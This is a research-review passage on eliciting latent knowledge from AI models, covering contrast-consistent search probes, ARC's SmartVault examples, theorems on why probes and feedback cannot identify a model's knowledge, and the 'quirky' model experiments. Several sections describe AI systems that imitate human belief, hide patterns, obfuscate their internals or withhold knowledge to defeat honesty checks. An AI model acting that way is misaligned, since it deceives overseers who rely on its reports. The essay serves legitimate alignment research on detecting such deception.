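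A more promising check compares the reporter's answers across many cases. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which an action, X, looks innocent but is a step in corrupting the camera. After X, there is a 49% chance of tampering and an independent 1% chance that the vault stops the robber. The diamond looks safe if either happens, which is about half the time. People don't understand X and think each event has a 1% chance. When they see the diamond, they consider the two explanations equally likely and rarely think both happened.

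Over many cases, a human simulator would report tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defence about 25% of the time, but would hardly ever report both together. If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator's answers would not show this gap, so finding one suggests that the reporter is using a different picture of the world from the one used to make the predictions.

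A bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern, but that takes extra computation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether some check of this kind could make honesty require less computation than hiding the pattern. The strongest human simulators might also be too slow or complex for training to find, or might be right about everything, as the Alignment Research Center concedes.

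### Answering with whatever comes first

Another of ARC's cases poses a particular problem for the confidence test. Christiano and colleagues imagine penalising a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it uses, which rewards answering early. In their case, a robber tampers with the camera and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will actually be safe is not yet settled. The reporter could stop at that point and answer "safe".

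Such a reporter would stop as soon as it had either the truth or what people will believe. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists this situation, where human belief is predictable before the truth, among conditions that make the problem hard.

People have no belief about a hard question for the reporter to find, so it would continue until it reached the truth and answer with confidence. The test would therefore select it, but it would give the wrong answer about the diamond because people are confidently mistaken about it. Burns's advice to use questions on which people have no opinion is sensible for telling opinion from knowledge, but this reporter also answers those questions correctly.

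Researchers would need to add cases in which people are sure of something false and someone else knows the truth, such as when the operator fools a watcher. These cases help only if the staged deceptions resemble the ones that matter. The Alignment Research Center also lists the possibility that undetectable tampering has nothing recognisable in common with detectable tampering.

### Using human uncertainty to find an imitator

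Some prize entries used human uncertainty in almost the opposite way to Burns. They tried to identify a human simulator by how easily it could be turned into a predictor of human behaviour. For example, researchers could train an extra model to predict people's answers from a reporter's activations, or measure how much they would have to change the reporter before it predicted human behaviour well.

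Easy questions don't help distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator, since any accurate reporter gives the same answers as people. The task could instead be to predict people's answers to questions they are uncertain about, or their estimates of their own uncertainty. A human simulator should already contain most of what is needed to make these predictions, while a direct translator should not.

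The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a human simulator that has been *obfuscated*, meaning rewritten so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can understand or reuse what is inside. Many cryptographers think a very strong form of obfuscation is possible. If training penalised reporters that were easy to adapt, it might produce an obfuscated human simulator that does badly at the extra prediction tasks but still answers ordinary questions as a human would. Even with the obfuscation, this simulator might be simpler and faster than a direct translator.

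This is a serious objection to making the check part of training. It is weaker if researchers apply the check only to a finished network, since nothing would have pushed that network towards scrambling.

### Simulated agents other than humans

A team that had tried to turn CCS into a deception detector argued that a very capable model would represent the beliefs of many agents besides humans. A model that acts among other AI systems has to predict what they will do, and it may represent their knowledge in much the same way as its own. Some of those systems would know as much as the model does, so the beliefs it simulates for them would also be confident on hard questions.

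A misaligned superhuman system would probably have a very good model of an aligned one. A careful reasoner also often imagines being wrong about something and works out what would follow, which means simulating an agent identical to itself except on that point. If that point were the question researchers cared about, the simulated agent would give the opposite of the model's own answer. The confidence test couldn't distinguish the two answers, since equally confident opposite answers get the same score.

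Burns had considered a model that also represents what a misaligned AI would say, and suggested looking for signs of lying. Suppose researchers have found the features for the simulated AI's answers and the model's own view, but don't know which is which. The simulated AI lies exactly where the two disagree. Lying deliberately requires keeping track of when to lie, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the simulated AI's representations than from the model's own. Burns thought researchers could measure this directly. This test wouldn't expose an agent that is sincerely mistaken, such as the imagined near-copy, because that agent has no lies to keep track of.

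The team thought it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents they simulate. If so, a search would have to target that difference, and the team had tried and failed to think of a way to do that. They had also looked for cases in which CCS picked up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but mostly got inconsistent and inaccurate probes. They still considered the argument very likely to be right, though it rested more on reasoning about future systems than on what they had found in existing ones.

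A commenter objected that text-trained models contain only simulated humans, since the team's main model, Chinchilla, had learned only to predict text. One of the team asked whether imaginary characters, or software that people talk to, might also help a model predict human writing. A model might even combine what it has learned into agents that appear nowhere in its data. The commenter agreed that this could happen, but added that later training may leave a chatbot with several personas, some of which appear only in unusual circumstances. In that case, "the model's own view" may not refer to any single set of beliefs.

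### Knowledge with no simple link to words

A probe can also fail because the model's knowledge has no simple connection to the sentence being evaluated. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that represents the world only as low-level physics. To answer how many people are in a room, a reporter would have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules, and finally whole bodies. The rule for doing this might be more complicated than a rule for predicting what people would say. The Alignment Research Center lists such mismatches among its hard conditions and sets no limit on how complicated the translation can be.

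A simple probe might then find human opinion but no other feature that behaves like truth. Its answers on hard questions would stay near 0.5, as they would if the model were copying uncertain experts. But this case needs a different remedy, because choosing less famous questions would not help.

Burns thought getting a model to consider whether a sentence is true should be much easier than getting it to state the answer, and a probe only needs the model to consider it. A suitable prompt or a small change in training, which Burns had suggested as help, might therefore be enough. Burns and the commenter who had worked on ELK were both interested in trying such methods on models like Go-playing networks, which don't start from a large body of true sentences. Success there would be better evidence than success with a language model, because a language model's training ties nearly everything it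 learns to words.

A model that predicts future news articles well may show knowledge in its predictions that no probe for true sentences can find.

Finally, a model that deliberately withholds what it knows could defeat any check that assumes its answers and activations reflect its knowledge.

### Few candidates or very many

How much these possibilities matter depends partly on how many candidates a search finds. Burns expected two to eight, or perhaps a thousand. The commenter who constructed 2ᵈ consistent probes expected an enormous number, and noted that allowing approximately consistent ones would add many more. The team that had worked on CCS also expected a very large number, because a network can store more features than it has activations by letting features share them (*superposition*). This leaves room for a great many simulated agents. Some features may also appear only with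 particular prompts, so researchers couldn't be sure they had found them all.

The two sides differ by more than a count of features suggests. If the number of learned features grows roughly with the square of the number of activations, a network with 4,096 activations per token might have about 17 million features. Picking one of them takes only 24 bits. If every combination of stored facts counts as a candidate instead, picking one could take thousands of bits.

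The commenter thought that thousands of bits could still be enough to find the truth. Correct answers to easy questions could supply some of these bits, up to one each. But suppose a network stores 300 independent facts and people can check 200 of them. Labels for those 200 reduce the number of candidates from 2³⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰, and the remaining candidates differ only on the 100 facts people can't check. Neither the confidence test nor more labels of the same kind would remove any of these candidates, so the missing information would have to come from something else, such as logical links between the facts people can check and the ones they can't.

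Another commenter asked whether very different systems might all arrive at the concept of truth because it is so useful, more so than the concept of what a human would think. That would support Burns's expectation of few candidates, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence that networks develop this way.

### Flagging a case if any coherent view calls it bad

The commenter who proposed rejecting any plan that some coherent view marks as bad gave a rule for scoring plans:

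badness = the highest consistency of any feature that labels the plan differently from plans known to be good

An AI could then search for plans that have a good predicted outcome after subtracting a large penalty for badness.

Similarly, Christiano and colleagues had earlier suggested training many reporters in different ways and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A faulty reporter is probably imitating people, so it will miss problems that people can't see. When reporters disagree, one that describes a problem no human would have noticed deserves attention even if it is outnumbered.

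This would deal with several failures at once, including a better human simulator or a simulated agent that gets the highest confidence score. It can't help if none of the features contain the model's knowledge.

The fallback produces more false alarms as the number of views grows. If each view independently flags 5% of harmless plans, three views together flag 14%, ten flag 40% and a hundred flag more than 99%. With the 2ᵈ probes, the rule would reject every plan, because half of the probes would call any given plan bad. The commenter's answer was to count only simple or prominent features, which works only if truth is one of them. Christiano and colleagues add that the argument fails if researchers train any reporter to raise alarms, or to differ from the others for the sake of it. So researchers can use the fallback without knowing which candidate is the truth, but only if there are few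 candidates.

### Checks for each failure

| What may happen | Answers on hard questions | Checks that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature copies experts who don't know | Near 0.5 | New questions that no expert has discussed; correct predictions of events that the probe leaves undecided |
| The feature picks an answer at random | Confident but arbitrary | Questions that somebody settles later; questions with no fact of the matter; changes to irrelevant details |
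| The reporter reasons better than people, but only from human evidence | Confident, and often right | Questions for which people lack the evidence; odd correlations across many cases |
| The reporter gives the truth or human belief, whichever it reaches first | Confident and right | Staged deceptions in which people are sure of something false |
| The feature holds the beliefs of a simulated agent | Confident, right or wrong | Signs of deliberate lying; flagging a case if any coherent view calls it bad |
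| The model's knowledge has no simple link to words | Near 0.5 | Prompts or training that make the model evaluate sentences; forecasts of observable events |
| The model withholds what it knows | Unpredictable | None of the above is reliable |

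## What has been proved about identifying a model's knowledge

The 2ᵈ consistent probes described earlier came from an invented network, but the difficulty is more general because it comes from the CCS loss itself. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), by the team that tried to turn CCS into a deception detector, proves this with two theorems. The first is that a probe for any yes/no property of the questions can reach the best possible loss. The second gives a way to turn any probe into one that gives any chosen answers, at the same loss.

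### Any yes/no property can get a perfect loss

Let h be any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0. It could be "the correct answer is Yes", "the question contains a digit" or the result of a coin toss. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero CCS loss, and its answer to every question is h.

Two questions are enough to show why. The correct answer to both is Yes, and h is 1 if the question contains a digit.

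| Question | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | [min(0, 1)]² = 0 | No |
| Is 7 a prime number? | 1 | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | [min(1, 0)]² = 0 | Yes |

The probe gets a perfect loss and is wrong about cats. The calculation never used the meaning of h. It only needed one of p⁺ and p⁻ to be 1 and the other to be 0, so it works for any rule and any number of questions. With 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, all with zero loss, and only one of them is right throughout. (A real probe ends in a sigmoid, which never quite reaches 0 or 1, so its loss can come as close to zero as one likes but can't get there.)

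The second theorem starts from any probe, even an imperfect one, and any list of answers. Wherever the probe disagrees with the list, the construction replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. Averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ gives a probability of 0.85 for Yes. After the flip, p⁺ is 0.1 and p⁻ is 0.8, so the probability of Yes is 0.15. The consistency loss is 0.01 before and after the flip.

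The confidence loss needs a small correction for this to work. The original loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 after the flip because it rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this bias, so they use the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1, which gives 0.01 both before and after the flip.

### What the flips do to the confidence test

In the earlier example, reversing all of feature B's answers left its confidence score at 0.88, and reversing only some of them would do the same. With four hard questions, there are 16 versions of the feature, one for each possible set of answers, and they all get the same score. Ordinary questions can show which end of a feature means "true", but they wouldn't help choose among the 16 versions, which could all agree on them.

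A worse problem follows from the first theorem, because a probe for an arbitrary property gives 0 or 1 every time and so has an average confidence of 1. It would beat a well-calibrated representation of the model's own view, as would the feature that picks answers at random.

But the theorems, like the 2ᵈ construction, cover every possible probe, so they undermine the test in practice only if a search would find some of the bad ones.

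### From "exists" to "is learned"

Farquhar and colleagues say they do not prove that CCS finds these probes or that a linear probe can express them. The probe CCS finds depends on the prompt, the training procedure and the model, and they know of no theoretical reason to expect it to be the one for knowledge.

A linear probe is more limited than the theorems allow, but with a small set of questions the limit hardly matters. Suppose a network has 4,096 activations per token. The probe then has 4,096 weights, and each question makes two demands on them: a high value for one text and a low value for the other. For up to about 2,000 questions, some choice of weights will normally produce any list of answers, as long as the list contains at least one Yes and one No. (Normalisation rules out a list that is all Yes or all No.)

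Nothing makes a probe that fits its training questions this way consistent on new ones. Researchers can measure the CCS loss on held-out questions and discard the probes with high loss. This removes most of the 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, but it can't rule out a probe that tracks a property the network itself represents.

To get a low loss using such a property, the probe must also combine it with the last word of the text, because it has to give opposite values to the "Yes" and "No" texts of the same question. In the digit example, the probe should give a high value when the question contains a digit and the text ends in "Yes", or when the question contains no digit and the text ends in "No". A linear probe can do this only if the activations have a direction for that combination.

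In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors suggested that networks often have such directions. Another researcher found this surprising as a general claim. If networks always had them, a classifier trained on one feature while a second stayed fixed could easily fail once the second changed, which doesn't usually happen. The author replied that the plain feature's direction is probably more prominent than the combination's, so a classifier would normally learn the plain one. CCS is unusual because normalisation removes the plain direction for the last word. Removing the combinations as well would remove what CCS is trying to find, because whether "Are cats mammals? No" is true also depends on a combination of the right answer and the last word.

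Some theoretical work is more encouraging. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small, one-layer language model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later in training, it began to separate true statements from false ones along a linear direction, which helped it predict what came next.

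This is close to Burns's argument that tracking whether a text has been right so far helps to predict the rest. Ravfogel and colleagues also found supporting evidence in ordinary pre-trained models. But the small model's training text contained the facts, so the result doesn't show that a network would evaluate statements whose truth no author knew.

### When feedback rewards honest answers

Unlike CCS, most training uses feedback on answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether feedback alone can produce an honest system. They describe the situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with circles for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for its rewards. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

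The first example is an AI that answers questions about weather reports. It sees the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers can't observe it, so they can't directly reward the AI for being right about it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The AI may still be able to infer sunshine from the measurements.

The paper keeps the true workings of the world separate from the agent's own model of them. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. It is *honest* if it is the agent's best guess, which means that for every alternative answer ŷ,

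Pr_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

where Y is the fact in question, y is the answer given, and Pr_A is the probability under the agent's own model. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes repeat a wrong call, which is honest but not truthful. So is the mistake of a referee who wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call.

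This definition doesn't account for confidence. Under it, a best guess with a probability of 51% is as honest as one with a probability of 99%, so a system that met the definition might still not supply the probabilities that the confidence test needs.

Correct feedback does reward honesty. If someone checks every decision against an infallible video, the first referee does best by making the call that seems most likely to be correct, and is right 99% of the time. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers are identical when the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough.

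The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Roughly, if an agent performs within a small amount δ of the best possible however the environment changes, it must have a model of that environment with errors of at most Cδ, for some constant C. If the observations settle the question, the right answer has a true probability of 1, and the agent assigns it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is below one half, the right answer is the agent's best guess.

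When the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that maximizes its reward will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. Suppose a model puts the probability that a popular claim is false at 95%, but expects 90% of raters to accept the claim as true. Answering "true" then earns the reward 90% of the time, compared with 10% for "false". Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful. If raters mark one answer in ten wrongly at random, the honest answer still earns the most reward.

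### Why perfect feedback is not enough

The impossibility theorem assumes the more favorable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct, and is later given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. If the evaluator is never wrong in training, the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator then performs perfectly in training, but gives wrong answers once the evaluator makes mistakes. If the training method could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, it could produce this one. Friedl and colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator because the evaluator need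 not be human. It is otherwise the same as the human simulator in the SmartVault example.

The theorem depends almost entirely on that last condition, that the method is *indifferent* between fully capable agents. This means that, for all the developers know, the method might produce either one. Given this assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly: no feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent.

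Real training finds some solutions much more easily than others, so it isn't neutral. The theorem wouldn't apply to developers who could prove that training always finds the direct translator, because they would no longer be indifferent. Nobody has such a proof, and Christiano and colleagues describe cases in which imitating people is simpler than translating, which suggests that training could also favour the human simulator.

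The other assumptions mostly make the developers' task easier. The paper assumes that the AI and the humans share the same concepts, that every question has a clear meaning, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The problem therefore arises even when the AI doesn't think in alien terms. The paper also assumes that every agent makes perfect use of its own model of the world, which leaves out questions like the one about the prime factor, which are hard only because of the reasoning they need.

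### Not certain and not likely

The theorem doesn't establish how likely an indifferent method is to produce a human simulator. It would hold whether this happened once in a billion attempts or nearly every time. Showing that the method probably produces one, and not just that it could, requires an argument about which systems training tends to find.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to supply one for a proposed system that only makes predictions and never learns from the consequences of giving them. Under their assumptions,

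probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training, among predictors with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. This argument is much less convincing for imitation of people, because a single simple rule, "repeat what people believe", produces many coordinated errors at once, and human text is full of evidence for that rule.

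Bengio and colleagues propose a separate way to address imitation. They would rewrite the training text so that most of it takes the form "this source asserted X", and treat "X is true" as a separate unknown that helps explain why the source asserted it. One could then ask the system whether a source asserted X or whether X is true, which would neatly separate the two things Burns wanted to tell apart. However, the paper gives requirements for the rewriting but no finished method. It also acknowledges that the system might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and doesn't claim to solve ELK in full.

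### What access to the internals adds

The confidence test reads activations, so a theorem about behaviour doesn't apply to it directly. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for tests that use only inputs and outputs, then points out that two systems can give identical answers but compute them differently. Examining a model's internals can separate two explanations if they involve systematically different computations, though the paper doesn't claim that current tools are good enough to do this.

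Still, researchers have to choose a probe on some evidence, and the same argument applies to probes that agree on every question people can check. Besides confidence on hard questions, researchers can use evidence from interventions, in which they change the activations along a candidate direction and check whether the model's output changes as it should. In a common version, they use a mathematical map to choose part of the internal state for one input, then replace it with the corresponding part from another input. If the output always changes as some simple algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements that algorithm.

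In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a result much like the first CCS theorem. If the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm for the task it performs. In experiments, they even got perfect matches from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Here too, a map may exist but not generalise. The learned map failed when the test sentences used people's names that did not appear in the training sentences.

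Restricting the map to linear ones helps only partly. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes a hypothetical language model that correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. The model also has a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. A map that combines this neuron with the direction controlling the verb makes the subject's gender appear to determine whether the verb is singular or plural. The researchers also found similar false features in real models, on grammar and two-digit addition.

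The same could happen with truth. Activations might contain one direction that separates true statements from false ones and an unrelated direction that pushes the output towards "Yes". A method that combined the two would make it look as if the model bases its answers on truth when it doesn't. Passing an intervention test is therefore good evidence against a feature like the digit rule only if researchers have ruled out such a combination.

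More encouragingly, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, which one can recover from the agent's choices with limited error. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that such a model guides the agent and derives bounds on how well one can predict its behaviour in new settings from its past behaviour. Recovering what an agent expects to happen could expose knowledge that its answers leave out, but somebody would still have to translate that knowledge into human terms.

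*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) covers a class of models that includes GPT-style language models. If two of these models give exactly the same probabilities for every output, and their representations are varied enough, one model's representations are a reversible linear transformation of the other's. A direction found in one would therefore have a counterpart in the other. However, the paper also constructs models with nearly the same outputs and very different representations, and in practice no one could observe more than that two models' outputs are nearly the same. Neither result identifies which direction represents truth.

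What would identify a model's knowledge is partly a philosophical question. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) expects many structures inside a model to be roughly coherent, so it also requires a representation of belief to be accurate, to be used by the model, and to work the same way across different subjects, which it calls uniformity. The confidence test depends on uniformity whenever researchers apply a feature found on other questions to questions that people confidently get wrong. A feature whose answers are flipped on hard questions would fail the uniformity requirement if the flips followed no pattern the network represents. A simulated agent's beliefs might meet it, since that agent could also have views on every subject.

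## Experiments that search a model's activations for knowledge

The theorems do not show which probes a search will find in a trained network. The experiments closest to Burns's proposal date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are very weak by current standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested whether ordinary probes, trained on correct answers, still work on harder questions and other subjects.

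### What CCS achieved in 2022

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering film reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about short passages, among other material. Most datasets had 1,000 examples, with the two answers equally common. The experiment tested whether a probe could find right answers without labels, but it didn't include hard questions in Burns's sense, since people can answer nearly all of the questions in these datasets.

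| Model | Direct answers (% correct) | CCS | Probe trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| **Average** | **67.2** | **71.2** | **83.7** |

The table leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T5 accounts for most of the average gain of four points, and the other four models gained less than two points on average. CCS also closed only about a quarter of the gap between direct answers and a probe trained with labels.

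The probes carried over from one kind of task to another. A probe fitted only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so CCS found something more general than a quirk of one dataset.

The misleading prompts, which began with wrongly answered questions, made UnifiedQA's direct answers less accurate, but CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations therefore seem to contain knowledge that its answers didn't reflect. However, Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that models behaved much the same when the preceding questions had correct answers. UnifiedQA may have answered less accurately because the unusual format confused it, not because it was imitating mistakes.

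The result also depended on whether the activations came from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question, or its decoder, which writes the answer. CCS's accuracy held up in the encoder but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% in the decoder, about as much as the accuracy of the direct answers did.

### How much of the result came from CCS

Using the test questions to choose the better of each probe's two readings can be a large advantage. Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets. For a probe that guesses at random on 400 questions, this choice would raise the expected score only from 50% to about 52%.

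Random probes can do this because the two texts in a contrast pair differ almost only in their last word and their truth. Once normalisation has removed most of the last word's effect, many directions in the activations reflect some of the difference in truth. A probe that points the wrong way may be right only 25% of the time, but choosing the better reading reverses its answers and raises its accuracy to 75%.

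Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still removes four-fifths of the errors and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. That is fair, but 50% was the wrong baseline for judging CCS.

The contrast pairs also matter more than the CCS losses. Burns and colleagues tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most. They applied it to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations and got 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. The reason is partly mathematical. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the two texts along some direction, and normalisation has made both average zero, then

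variance of (s⁺ − s⁻) = average of (s⁺)² + average of (s⁻)² − 2 × average of (s⁺ × s⁻)

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, a kind of confidence, and the last term adds to the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, a kind of consistency. So PCA on contrast pairs rewards roughly the same properties as the CCS losses, though it contains no explicit rule about truth. Farquhar and colleagues later found that the two methods agreed more often than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

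Roger also tried a repeated search similar to one Burns had proposed for listing all the candidates. After finding each probe, Roger ran CCS again and required the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy had declined only slightly after 20 rounds. Combinations of these probes often worked too, so Roger estimated that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, rather than the one to three bits Burns had usually imagined.

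Burns wanted to know whether the 20 probes sorted statements in roughly the same way, in which case they could count as one candidate. Roger also found that removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, reduced every probe's accuracy to about 50%. This is some evidence that the probes may all have been detecting the same distinction imperfectly. But the experiment used questions on which accurate probes have to agree. They could still disagree on hard questions, where the choice between them matters.

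The most worrying finding for the confidence test is that the probes' probabilities were much less reliable than their answers, even on ordinary questions. On new questions, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by giving every statement a probability of 0.4. Roger found that the probes often classified both the "Yes" text and the "No" text as true, or both as false. They still picked the right answer fairly often, because they tended to give the correct text a higher probability.

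CCS may also need a balanced set of questions. According to *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, the method can fail when one answer is much more common than the other. Researchers need to know the answers to balance a set, so they can't do this for questions nobody can settle.

### Distracting words and simulated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS would detect truth when the text contained another consistent feature. They mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

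In the first experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% on the altered ones. The PCA probes sorted the altered prompts by the added word, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

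Real datasets don't have the word "banana" inserted at random, so the next experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion and depended little on the review. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

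Normalisation doesn't rule this out, even though it removes whatever all the "positive" texts have in common. In an invented example, one activation is 10 for a text ending in "positive" and 2 for one ending in "negative", plus 3 if that word matches Alice's opinion and minus 3 if it doesn't.

| Alice's opinion | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | "Positive" text after normalisation | "Negative" text after normalisation |
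|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 13 | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Negative | 7 | 5 | −3 | +3 |

Alice agrees with half of the "positive" texts and disagrees with the other half, so the effect of her agreement averages to zero. Normalisation subtracts only the average, so it leaves this distractor at full strength. Like truth, the distractor has opposite scores for the two texts of each pair. If its effect is larger than that of the review itself, PCA will find it first, and CCS often will too.

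Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in this example needn't represent what Alice believes, because it may only record whether two words in the prompt match. Their third experiment avoids this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The model saw examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, correctly identified the subject of a short text unless it was a company. It then had to identify the subjects of new texts. When the subject was a company, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give. These probes did well on other subjects, so they hadn't simply failed to learn the task. The PCA probes mostly gave the right answers.

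This is the best direct evidence that CCS can find a simulated person's view instead of the truth. The confidence test wouldn't help, because Alice has a definite opinion about every company.

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the instructions in the prompt. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. With a plain prompt, the unsupervised probes did poorly on Chinchilla. Their accuracy rose when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoided common myths, whether or not it attributed them to a "Professor Smith". The other models showed less systematic differences. On a question nobody can settle, researchers would be unable to choose between prompts by measuring accuracy.

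In all of these experiments, a probe trained on correct answers worked well, so the activations still contained information about the right answer. The unsupervised methods failed to select it.

### Models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers in particular contexts. They started with eight language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on each of twelve datasets, which produced 96 models. They trained each copy to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. For example, Bob calls a city the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city, and accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

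The researchers then trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything well below 0.5 means the probe has things backwards. To compare methods, they calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers each probe recovered:

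gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe that has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling comes from one that has learned the truth from Alice's prompts. The best method, an ordinary probe trained on labelled contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the two.

A stricter test used the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. Harder questions involved, for example, larger numbers or smaller cities. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. The probe's answers were mostly right even though the model's output was different and the training data included no labels for questions that hard.

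Mallen and colleagues got these results from the middle layers. Probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answers instead, perhaps because the activations there mostly serve to produce the next word. The researchers therefore needed a way to choose a layer using only the easy questions, and they took the earliest one where the probe did nearly as well as at the best layer.

| Method | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
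|---|---|
| Labelled contrast pairs, Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS, Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs, Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs, all questions | 36% |
| CCS, all questions | 15% |

The last two rows show that unsupervised methods did much worse when their training questions included ones too hard to label, although the ability to use such questions is their supposed advantage. On one model, Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the questions also cut the share of the gap that CCS recovered from 67% to zero, while the labelled contrast-pair probe only fell from 87% to 83%. When CCS did work, though, it rarely switched to Bob's answers.

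It is less clear what experiments with planted errors show about knowledge that researchers did not deliberately train into a model. The experiment is possible because the researchers know both what a quirky model can work out and what it will say. But they also trained every model to answer correctly for Alice, which required the network to compute the truth and use it in that context. The experiment shows that a network trained this way usually still computes the truth when it answers as Bob.

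An ordinary model has no equivalent of Alice for questions beyond human ability, and it may represent only what people would say about them. People's errors also vary more than Bob's, which follow one simple rule per dataset. I would therefore treat the 75% figure as optimistic for real hard questions. Quirky models are more useful for ruling methods out, since a method that can't find planted knowledge is unlikely to find knowledge that wasn't planted.

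### Harder questions and other subjects

For the confidence test, researchers have to fit a probe on ordinary questions and then rely on it for very different ones. Recent studies of *truth probes*, which learn from statements labelled true or false, give some idea of how reliable this is. These studies all use open models, since outsiders usually can't read the activations of the leading commercial ones.

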